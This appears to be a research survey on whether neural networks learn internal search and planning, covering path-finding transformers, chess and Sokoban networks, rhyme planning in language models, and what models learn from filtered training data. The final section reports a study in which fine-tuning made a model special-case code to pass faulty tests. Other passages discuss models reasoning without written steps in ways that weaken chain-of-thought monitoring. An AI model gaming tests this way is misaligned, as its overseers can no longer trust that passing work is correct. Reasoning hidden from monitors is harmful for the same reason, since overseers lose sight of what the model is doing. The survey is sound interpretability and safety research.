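Path-finding problems are convenient for studying whether training produces this kind of look-ahead. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a list of one-way links between numbered points, along with a start and a goal. The network had to output the next point on a path to the goal. Simple proofs have the same structure. Suppose that mammals have fur and are warm-blooded, that furry animals shed, and that warm-blooded animals can shiver. To prove that Alice, a mammal, can shiver, one should first infer that she is warm-blooded, because inferring that she has fur leads only to the conclusion that she sheds.

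The choice of training problems made a large difference. When the researchers generated graphs at random, most problems required looking only one or two steps ahead, and the trained network did badly on those that required five. They then made problems of every distance equally common and removed patterns that would let a network guess the answer. A six-layer network trained on these problems was almost perfect on all the kinds of graph they tested. Another network, trained on distances of up to 12 steps, could also solve problems of 13 and 14 steps, but no longer ones.

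Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and inputs to work out how the trained networks did this. For each point, the network stores the set of points reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If one layer records that point 1 leads to point 3 and that point 3 leads to point 5, the next can record that point 1 leads to point 5. The distance covered can double with each layer, so a path of 32 steps needs five doublings. The network checks the possible next points against the goal, so this fits the definition of internal search, even though the network never lists complete routes.

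The training data were correct next steps on valid paths, not always the shortest, which a program rather than a language model picked at random. A student would see much the same data if a base model wrote random routes and a pass/fail filter kept those that reached the goal. The experiment is therefore fairly close to filtered imitation, except that its data had shortcuts removed, unlike ordinary filtered data.

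A pass/fail filter can even increase the advantage of learning shortcuts. Suppose half the prompts need one step of look-ahead and half need five, and the base model solves 80 per cent of the first kind and 5 per cent of the second. If developers sample every prompt equally often and keep every correct answer, 94 per cent of the training data will come from the one-step prompts.

With the network's size fixed, the share of training runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks didn't reliably need less training. Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training would not teach future transformers to solve this task, though they allowed that much larger models might behave differently. Their networks were tiny compared with language models.

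Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved how far ahead a network of a given depth can look by this sort of doubling. Their networks carry out depth-first search, which follows one route until it finds the goal or runs out of unvisited points, then steps back and tries another branch. The network writes every move as a token, including the steps back. Before each move, a network with k layers (three or more) can check whether the goal lies within

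1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. The first layer puts the information about each link in one place, and the second finds which points are one step away from each point. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles that distance. The last layer checks which neighbours of the current point have the goal within range, and the move to the neighbour adds the 1. Three layers can look 2 steps ahead, six layers 9 steps and ten layers 129. If several neighbours qualify, the network takes the first in a fixed order, so it may miss the shortest route.

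Such a network would be doing internal search before each move, but Ma and Sojoudi set its weights by hand. Their theorem about training covers a two-layer network that doesn't look ahead. It only has to move to an unvisited neighbour, or step back if there are none. They fixed the first layer, trained only part of the second, and started it from weights with a convenient pattern. They used search traces on a single graph with several dead-end branches as training data, relabelling the graph's points in every possible way.

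Under these conditions, gradient training provably leads to a rule that works on every graph with the same number of points. In an experiment with 16 points, the network eventually chose correct moves in all 64,325 test positions, taken from 300 random graphs. Training can therefore find a general search procedure from the traces of a single graph, which is some evidence against the worry that gradient descent would never find one. But these traces included every dead end and retreat, which may be missing from data filtered to keep only finished answers.

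### Choosing among candidates

In *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the network only had to choose which unvisited position in a tree to explore next. An outside program supplied the candidates by revealing branches as the network explored, and gave a noisy score for each position visited.

Kim and colleagues worked out by hand weights that let an idealised transformer search a tree. Three layers are enough for a greedy strategy. The first marks which positions have already been visited, the second gives each unvisited position its parent's score, and the third picks the position with the highest score. Twelve layers are enough for more elaborate strategies that start from the root of the tree and choose a branch at each level, including UCT, which balances promising branches against little-explored ones. The number of layers doesn't depend on how long the search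 runs, but the width of the network has to grow with the number of candidates.

The greedy construction is an especially plain case of internal search, since it attaches a score to each candidate and picks the highest. It leaves out generating the candidates and judging how good they are, which would probably be the hardest parts for a student.

Kim and colleagues also trained eight-layer transformers on traces of each strategy. On new problems, the networks succeeded about as often as the strategies they imitated. But their individual choices matched those of the greedy strategy and other simple ones closely, and those of the branch-by-branch strategies much less closely. One reason was that the traces recorded which position a strategy chose but not the route through the tree that led to the choice. Training a student network on answers without the reasoning behind them poses a similar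 problem, so the student could match the filter's scores by a different procedure.

Training on search traces can also improve a full-sized language model. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on traces in which another language model and UCT together searched for a target among linked academic papers. Fine-tuning raised the model's success rate from 26 to 50 per cent. Letting UCT make the choices for the fine-tuned model raised the rate only to 55 per cent, so the model had learned to choose nearly as well on its own.

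### Stored maps and abandoned paths

A network that always works on the same graph has less need to search. In *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained each of their networks on one fixed graph and left the graph out of the prompt. The network had to learn the links from valid paths and then find paths between new pairs of points. The paper describes a one-layer solution that stores two tables. The first records which points each point links to, and the second records which points it can eventually reach. For every possible next point, the network adds an entry from each table. A point that scores on both is a good move, because the current point links to it and it can reach the destination.

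This solution estimates continuation values directly. The network stores whether the goal can still be reached from a given point, so it doesn't have to look ahead. In Saparov and colleagues' experiment, every problem came with a new graph, so stored facts would have been useless. The contrast supports the argument that varied problems favour search. A student's training set may mix such problems with ones where stored facts help.

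Feng and colleagues mainly asked whether a network can learn to notice its own mistakes. They added training examples in which a valid path was followed by a move along a nonexistent link and then a special abort token. They trained the network to predict only the abort token on these examples, so it learned to recognise bad moves without learning to make them. The labels marked only impossible moves, not dead ends, so the network did not have to judge whether a legal path was still worth following.

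Detecting an impossible move requires combining information about the previous point and the current point. Suppose there are links from A to B and from C to D, but none from A to D or from C to B. If the network scored each move by adding one score for the previous point and another for the current point, the combined scores of the two valid moves would equal those of the two invalid moves, so no threshold could separate the two pairs. The feed-forward part of a transformer layer, which processes each position separately after attention has gathered information there, can combine the two points in ways other than adding separate scores.

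Feng and colleagues tested whether trained networks worked like this. They gave the networks paths that ended in an impossible move, interfered with one part of the computation at a time, and measured the probability of the abort token.

| Change to the network or its input | Probability of aborting |
|---|---|
| None | 0.987 |
| Stop the attention head that looks most at the previous point from seeing it | 0.089 |
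| Stop both attention heads from seeing it | 0.008 |
| Replace the previous point with one that makes the last move valid | 0.001 |
| Remove the output of the feed-forward part | 0.000 |

The network therefore uses information about the previous point, which the feed-forward part turns into a decision about whether to abort. Networks trained only on valid paths gave the previous point slightly less attention than other points along the path, while networks with abort training gave it about 2.5 times the average attention. There was little sign that training on valid paths alone produced this check, and a student trained on filtered outputs is likewise trained only on the outputs that passed.

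Feng and colleagues then had an outside program restart the network whenever it aborted. On graphs, the larger networks needed fewer than 1.1 attempts on average and returned a valid path 98.9 to 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 95.0 to 98.3 per cent for networks without abort training. Success also rose by 8 percentage points in a number game called Countdown and by 9 in mazes. The network checks whether each move is allowed, which is part of the criterion, but never compares one path with another. The search consists of repeated attempts run by the outside program.

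### Search on the page

When the filtered outputs include the reasoning along with the answer, the student can learn to search in writing by proposing a step, checking it in a later pass, and returning to an earlier point if the check fails. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which repeatedly trains a network to imitate the written reasoning from attempts that succeed.

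Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, applied STaR to a model that had already learned to search in writing. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, one way to reach 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 is (74 + 24) − (36 + 44). They generated 500,000 search traces with 12 simple search programs. The traces included wrong turns and backtracking, and only 57 per cent of them reached the target.

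A language model with 250 million parameters, trained from scratch on these traces, solved 51 per cent of new problems. The same kind of model solved 26 per cent when trained on only the correct steps for the same problems, even though every one of its examples contained a solution. This second model saw each correct step, not just the final answer, but it saw no examples of how to recover from a wrong step. Programs generated both sets of training data, and neither was a set of filtered outputs.

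Gandhi and colleagues then sampled the search-trained model's own traces, kept 100,000 that reached the target, and fine-tuned the model on them. After three rounds, the share of test problems it solved had risen by about 5 percentage points. It also made fewer arithmetic errors, found solutions after visiting fewer positions, and visited more of the positions favoured by one of the two rules of thumb in the original search programs. Imitating filtered outputs therefore made an existing search more efficient, but the experiment can't show whether it would have produced search in a model that had not been trained on search.

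The traces listed the positions that the programs explored but not the scores that guided the search, so the model had to decide within its forward passes which position looked most promising. It might have done so by comparing several positions or by applying a heuristic to each.

A filter can also remove search from the training data. A scorer that gives short answers higher scores will tend to discard attempts that went down a wrong path and recovered, leaving clean solutions like those the weaker Countdown model was trained on. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes a way to use optimal solutions without losing the search. The method takes one of the model's failed searches, inserts the next step of an optimal solution, and has the model continue searching from there. The finished trace still resembles the model's own output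 but includes all the correct steps.

A network trained only on answers has to do much more computation in a single pass. With four numbers in Countdown, there are up to 24 choices for the first operation, 12 for the second and 4 for the third, or 1,152 sequences. A model that writes out its search can try these a few at a time. A student that learned only from finished expressions would have to choose the first operation before writing anything, so it would need either a good heuristic or a way to check many combinations in parallel.

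Learning to search can still be hard when the search is written out step by step. Saparov and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move in a depth-first search, and three layers were enough for every size of graph they tried. But larger graphs were still harder to learn, and making the networks bigger didn't reduce the total computation that training required.

### Solving problems without writing

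In 2023, language models could do very little search without writing out intermediate steps. In an informal test, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had to name the candidate with the highest value from a set of several. Each candidate was a short list of digits and an index, counted from zero, and its value was the digit at that index. For example, the list 3, 2, 1 with index 1 has the value 2.

Both models did best when they could explain their reasoning first. When they had to answer with a single letter, GPT-3.5-turbo failed whether the instructions came before or after the candidates. GPT-4-turbo had some success when the instructions came first, since it could then work out each candidate's value while reading it and only had to compare the values at the end. It failed when the instructions came last and it had to find and compare all the values in the last few token positions, where it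 could not easily reuse one circuit for every candidate. However, working out even one value was nearly as hard for GPT-4-turbo when the instructions came last, so the failure may have had little to do with comparing.

Models now solve much harder problems without written working. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. AISI's tests included mathematics problems that models had to solve without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

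These times measure how hard the problems are for people, so they don't show how many steps the model took or whether it compared alternatives. The model might recognise a type of problem that a student would have to explore. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that a forward pass is too short for substantial reasoning.

Much of a model's ability to reason without written steps seems to come from its base model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do this better when their base version has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. A student that starts as a copy of a strong base model may therefore already be able to compare options without writing them out, so fine-tuning would not have to teach it to search from scratch.

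OpenAI found that some architectural changes also help. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) notes reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before writing each token, which allows longer chains of calculation without adding weights and lets the network reuse one search routine within a single pass. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, the layers that extend the look-ahead all perform the same operation, so a network that ran one such layer ten times could, in principle, multiply the distance it covers by 1,024.

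## Look-ahead found inside networks that play games and write text

The path-finding networks were small, and researchers designed their training data to require look-ahead. Other studies have searched for look-ahead in networks trained only to play a game well or predict text.

Such a study can show that a network represents something that would happen later, such as the move after its next one. To be evidence of internal search, it must also show that the network evaluates several candidates and that its output depends on those evaluations.

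### A chess network that imitates a search

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network produces a policy, which is a probability for every legal move, and an estimate of who will win. The search uses both to explore possible continuations, visiting promising moves more often, and then plays the most visited move. Developers train the policy to match each move's share of the visits.

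Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a chess network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network had learned from searches run by an earlier model. This resembles filtered imitation, because a process outside the network compared the candidates and the network copied the outcome. But the network learned from the share of search visits each move received, which also contains information about the moves that weren't chosen and depends on what could happen many moves later. A network trained on only the best of 16 finished answers gets less information about the consequences of each choice.

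Jenner and colleagues switched off the search and tested whether the network looks ahead by itself. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with one winning move and a recorded best continuation. They dropped the puzzles that the main network got wrong and those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since heuristics might be enough for the easier ones. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn can capture it, Black captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the checkmate, which is the third move if each player's turn counts as one.

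The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could change the activations on one square at a time. For each puzzle, they made a slightly different board that changed the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran the network on the original board and replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered board. Replacing the layer 10 activations on the square where the third move would land had an average effect large enough to cut the correct move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent.

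One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this single connection to zero was enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between, such as squares a knight's move apart. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the square it would later occupy. In 60 per cent of these puzzles, the correct move lost at least as much probability as in the layer 12 test. The network therefore seems to use these heads to work out what a piece could do after it has moved.

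A probe trained to find the third move's destination from the network's activations was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

These results show that Leela represents a future move and that its choice of move depends on that representation. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different continuations. They also chose positions that were especially likely to require look-ahead. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece, in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern.

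### Whether Leela compares rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer continuations and found traces of look-ahead up to the seventh move, the player's own fourth turn. Interfering with the fifth move's destination square affected the network's choice in most types of five-move puzzle. A probe for the seventh move's destination square had low accuracy but did better than one trained on a random network.

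The mechanism varied with the position. The layer 12 head mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and it mattered more when the line ended in checkmate than when it didn't. Another head in the same layer mattered more in positions without checkmate. The heads responded to similar patterns whether they occurred early or late in the continuation, which suggests that the network uses some of the same components for different future moves.

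Cruz then collected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Interfering with the third move's destination in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. Part of this shift is automatic, since the probabilities must add up to one. But what follows each move could affect their relative probabilities only if the network had worked out something about both continuations. This comes close to an internal search over two candidates. Cruz cautions that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

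In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how a newer Leela network handles competing moves. They split its computation into thousands of features, many of which had a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy rook defends this square". For each of the network's top two moves, they listed the 100 features that most affected that move's probability. On average, the two lists shared only about 7 per cent of their features. When the network strongly preferred one move, removing a feature on one list changed later features on the same list by an average of 67 per cent, and those on the other by about 2 per cent.

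Leela therefore seems to evaluate moves in parallel, through mostly separate calculations, and to combine the results near the end. A chessboard makes this unusually easy. Each move has its own starting square and destination, and the network applies the same weights at every square, so one set of weights can evaluate many moves at once. A language model about to write an answer has no such ready-made places to store candidate answers.

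In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, White could checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 29 per cent and a different capture 36 per cent. When the researchers changed the activations so that an enemy rook seemed to defend the pawn, the probability of the checkmating move fell to 9 per cent. When they removed a feature that detected one of White's own pawns near its king, the probability rose to 91 per cent. The network's evaluation of each move affected its choice, but a detail unrelated to the checkmate had distorted that evaluation. Since the checkmate takes only one move, the example doesn't show that the evaluation relied on look-ahead.

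### Winning moves that the network finds and then discards

Look-ahead can find the right move without determining which move the network plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues. They fed the activations from each layer directly into the final stage that selects a move, to see what the network would have played if it had stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first after a middle layer but no longer did by the end. They call these "forgotten puzzles".

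They used the same difficulty criteria as Jenner and colleagues and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the network would play the rest of the winning line correctly once given the right first move. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

They then repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. The third move's destination was unusually important, and cutting the single connection in layer 12 reduced the correct move's probability. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. The network still looked ahead along the winning line, and this made the winning move more likely, but it gave another move a higher probability.

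About 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues measured this preference using formulas for king safety and threats from an older version of the chess program Stockfish. In the later layers, the network increasingly favoured safe moves over aggressive ones. When the researchers adjusted the activations in one late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. It solved 519 puzzles that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

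This is good causal evidence that a preference for safety helped to override the look-ahead. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because with the same adjustment the network also solved 34 per cent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Most puzzles are built around a winning attack, so a general push towards attacking moves would help even where the network had not already found the answer. On balance, the last layer improves play. In a tournament, the full network had a rating of 2,268, compared with 1,670 for the moves it would have chosen one layer earlier.

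To check whether the network was faithfully copying a search that also preferred safe moves, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles. The search gave the winning move 93 per cent of its visits on average, so a perfect imitator would almost always have played that move. They think such positions probably never came up in training, and that the network was applying a preference for safe moves that works well in ordinary games.

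The network also estimates who will win. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was more favourable for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move the network chose. But the network produces these estimates only if someone enters each resulting position separately. It can therefore rank the two positions correctly without using that ranking when it picks a move.

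Finding a mechanism inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do. On thousands of puzzles, Leela looked ahead but still chose a bad move, so a researcher could not have reliably predicted the move from the look-ahead, or concluded from the bad move that Leela had not looked ahead. Predicting the output also requires knowing how strongly the look-ahead influences the choice compared with everything else. A student trained on filtered answers could likewise contain a working search but rely on heuristics that had given the right result for nearly every kept answer. Its search might then have little effect on the unusual prompts where it would help most.

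### Strong play and a measure of skill

Strong play in a single pass is weaker evidence of look-ahead than these experiments. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks of up to 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million human games. The training data included the chance of winning after every legal move, as estimated through search by Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess programs. The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people in fast online games. It solved 95.4 per cent of a set of puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8 per cent, but in a tournament between programs its rating was about 400 points below Stockfish's.

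Ruoss and colleagues describe the network as playing without search, but a small search takes place outside it. A program runs the network once for each legal move, compares the estimated chances of winning, and plays the move with the highest chance. This is best-of-n with every legal move as a candidate and the network as the scorer. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the network may also look ahead internally when it estimates those chances, because its design and strength are similar to Leela's.

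Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to predict Stockfish's best move directly from the position. This is very close to filtered imitation, since a search scores all the candidate moves and the network learns to copy the highest-scoring move without being given the scores. They measured how well their networks played but did not examine how the networks chose moves.

A network's behaviour can suggest look-ahead without proving it. In an example from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a network advances a pawn to trap an enemy rook that has an enemy pawn behind it. If the pawn behind the rook is missing, the network doesn't try to trap the rook this way. The network might have checked where the rook could go next, or it might have learned a heuristic about rooks with pawns behind them.

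A network that imitates games can also learn to represent how well the players are playing. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained language models to predict the next character in written records of 16 million human games, with no filter for quality. A probe on the larger, 50-million-parameter model classified players as rated below 1,550 or above 2,050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent on a network with random weights. Estimating skill helps the model predict the next move because weak and strong players tend to choose different moves.

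Karvonen then subtracted the model's average activations during games between weak players from its average during games between strong players, and added the difference to its activations while it played a weak version of Stockfish. In normal games, this raised its win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent, while subtracting the difference cut the rate to 11.9 per cent. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding it raised the win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. The gain was probably larger in these games because the random moves looked like weak play, so the model had been predicting more weak moves.

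This suggests a way for a student to imitate filtered outputs without searching. If the base model already represents how competent a writer is, fine-tuning on the best answers could hold that representation at a high level. The student's answers would then improve without it comparing candidates or learning the details of the criterion. Karvonen's experiment fits this possibility but doesn't test it, because it involved no fine-tuning. The skill representation describes the player as a whole, so it isn't evidence that the model evaluates individual moves.

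### Planning in Sokoban

The most complete example of internal search comes from a network trained by reinforcement learning on its own play rather than by imitation. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. The network applies its three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move.

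Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that a network plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. They trained probes to read, for each square, which way the player would next push a box off it. Together, these directions often traced whole routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was using the extra time to improve its plan.

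The researchers also built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path. They added activations to the network that marked the short path as unused and pointed towards the long one. Depending on the layer changed, the network then solved the level by the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of cases. In another 200 levels, a similar change made the network push a box along a longer route in 56 to 81 per cent of cases. These experiments show that the plans affect what the network does. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, and consists mainly of examples in which the network replaced a planned route that turned out to be blocked or inefficient.

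Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, supplied much of the missing evidence by working out how parts of a similar network operate. The network stores its planned pushes in *channels*, grids of activations with one value per square of the level. Most of the movement channels represent a particular direction. Interfering with the 59 channels that hold the plan lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37.

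The weights between channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values, which spread back along the route and erase it. If two routes for the same box survive, the channels for their different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between these channels on a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. The network therefore represents several candidate routes, and it chooses between them by their strengths, which partly reflect whether the routes work.

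Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, and its internal objective differs slightly from the reward used to train it. Training deducts 0.1 points for each step, so shorter solutions earn more. But the channels don't encode route length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route tends to connect a box to a target first. The researchers were able to exploit this to make it take a longer one.

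The network's design also suits search. Like Leela, it applies the same weights to every square, so it can extend many routes at once. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* found in 2024 that the network often pauses before acting, and that its plan changes faster during these pauses.

### Planned words in language models

Text has no board squares where researchers can look for future moves, so they use sentences in which a later word affects an earlier one. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an accountant". To choose "an" instead of "a", it needs some information about the noun that follows.

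Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested this on five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". In the larger models, they found features for the planned noun, such as "accountant", that were already active before the model wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models tend to write anyway.

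Hanna and Ameisen count this as planning because the representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word, which they call forward planning, and to write earlier words that lead up to it, which they call backward planning. In this task, the model plans only one word ahead.

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for longer plans in rhyming couplets. Earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had found that, after a line ending in "grab it", the model used a representation of "rabbit" both to shape the whole next line and to end it. The Qwen-3 models did much less of this. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the words the models had written without the change. The models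 mostly kept track of the rhyme sound and used it near the end of the line. In a small minority of couplets, features for a specific word became active shortly before it, for instance before "night" in the phrase "in the night".

A probe alone would have been misleading about these couplets. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied 14 models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the coming rhyme much better from the activations at the line break than from those at the next word. They then replaced the line-break activations with those from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line ended with the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In every other model, the replacement had almost no effect, and the rhyme still depended on the activations at the last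 word of the first line.

Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, which copy information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break. They used only five pairs of prompts for the replacement test, so the 63 per cent figure is uncertain, with a likely range of 48 to 78 per cent. A separate test with more data showed the same contrast between Gemma and the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models.

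Both studies follow a single planned word or rhyme. Neither tests whether a model considers, for example, both "accountant" and "bookkeeper" and chooses the one that fits the sentence better. Their positive results show that a representation of a future word can affect an earlier choice. Cruz found more than this in Leela, and Taufeeque and colleagues found much more in the Sokoban network.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the way language models learn from text may reduce the pressure to plan. During training, the model always receives the correct earlier words, even if it would have written different ones. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can still learn to predict "accountant" from there. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes, so this training may put more pressure on it to plan.

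Filtered imitation works like ordinary training in this respect, because the student always sees the earlier words of a kept answer. Repeated rounds add some pressure to plan, because the filter then selects from answers the student wrote itself.

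## What language models learn from answers kept by a filter

Researchers have studied what a language model learns from selected answers by looking for the selection criterion in its activations and by testing its behaviour on tasks that the selection didn't cover. The activation studies mostly use models trained by reinforcement learning, while several of the behavioural experiments use models trained by filtered imitation.

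### Looking for the criterion in a model's activations

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to infer a training signal from the models trained with it. The language models were small, and the largest had about 2 billion parameters. In one task, reinforcement learning rewarded the models for continuing film reviews with positive words, based on a list in which people had rated each word from −4 to +4.

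Researchers broke the activations of the five layers that training had changed most into simpler features. They then compared sentences that differed in one word, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They treated the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" as a measure of how positive the feedback was that the model had learned for "great". They trained a probe to predict this learned feedback, and the features it relied on were similar to those GPT-4 identified as relevant to the training task.

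To predict film reviews well, a model has to distinguish "great" from "awful", whether or not anyone has rewarded it for positive words. Probing only the trained model therefore can't show what it learned from the feedback and what it had learned before.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for something closer to a filter's criterion: the model's chance of reaching a correct answer from a given point in its text. If a filter keeps only correct answers, the continuation value is proportional to this chance. They trained a probe to predict this chance from the model's neurons (here, the single numbers in a layer's activations), then kept only the neurons to which the probe gave the most weight. The probe worked about as well with less than 1 per cent of the neurons, which they named value neurons.

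The reduced probe's predictions were modestly accurate before the model started to answer. Given one question that the model would get right and one that it would get wrong, the probe rated the first higher 67 per cent of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and predicting from question length scored 62 per cent. For the smallest model, question length was a better predictor than the neurons. At the end of a finished answer, the probe mostly scored above 80 per cent.

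Xu and colleagues then set the top 1 per cent of value neurons to zero in the second layer of a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

| Test | What it measures | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Science questions | 82.2% | 66.2% |
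| PopQA | Recall of facts | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Recall of facts | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Removing the same number of random neurons hardly changed the mathematics score, so the model's reasoning depends on something in the chosen neurons, but that may not be an estimate of success. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons overlap with those that have unusually large activations. In the fifth layer, the same intervention cut the MATH500 score to 1.2 per cent, which looks more like general damage than the loss of one estimate. A more specific test would raise or lower the estimate and check whether the model changes its approach to the problem.

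They also found what they call dopamine neurons, which track how much each new paragraph changes the chance of success. An outside program used a probe on these neurons to choose among four candidates for each next step. Across three models, accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3 per cent with this method and 66.1 per cent with random choice. The activations therefore contained information that could have improved the answers but that the models had not fully used. The result isn't evidence of internal search, because the outside program compared the candidates and the neurons only had to rate text that already existed.

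Much of this representation existed before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues trained separate probes on the base model and on two models derived from it. About 44 per cent of the base model's top value neurons were also top value neurons in each derived model, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. A student that starts as a copy of a base model would probably inherit such neurons too. Finding them in the student would be little evidence of what filtering had taught it, unless the same probe worked much worse on the base model.

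### Honest answers that increased cheating

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained a student model to imitate filtered outputs, and it learned something other than the filter's rule. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a test for a function that finds the smallest of three numbers might expect 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A correct function returns 0 and fails this test. To pass, the code has to *special-case* the input, which means checking for those particular numbers and returning the wrong answer.

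The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its code, and said that it would get no reward otherwise. Another language model judged that 28 per cent of the resulting solutions were special-cased. The researchers sampled ten solutions to each problem, selected honest ones, and discarded any that still cheated. They then checked the remaining 146 examples by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed.

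They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions but deleted the instruction to pass the tests from the training prompts, so each solution appeared to answer an ordinary request. On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model special-cased its code significantly more often than the original model did. When they kept the instruction, training on honest solutions made special-casing less common.

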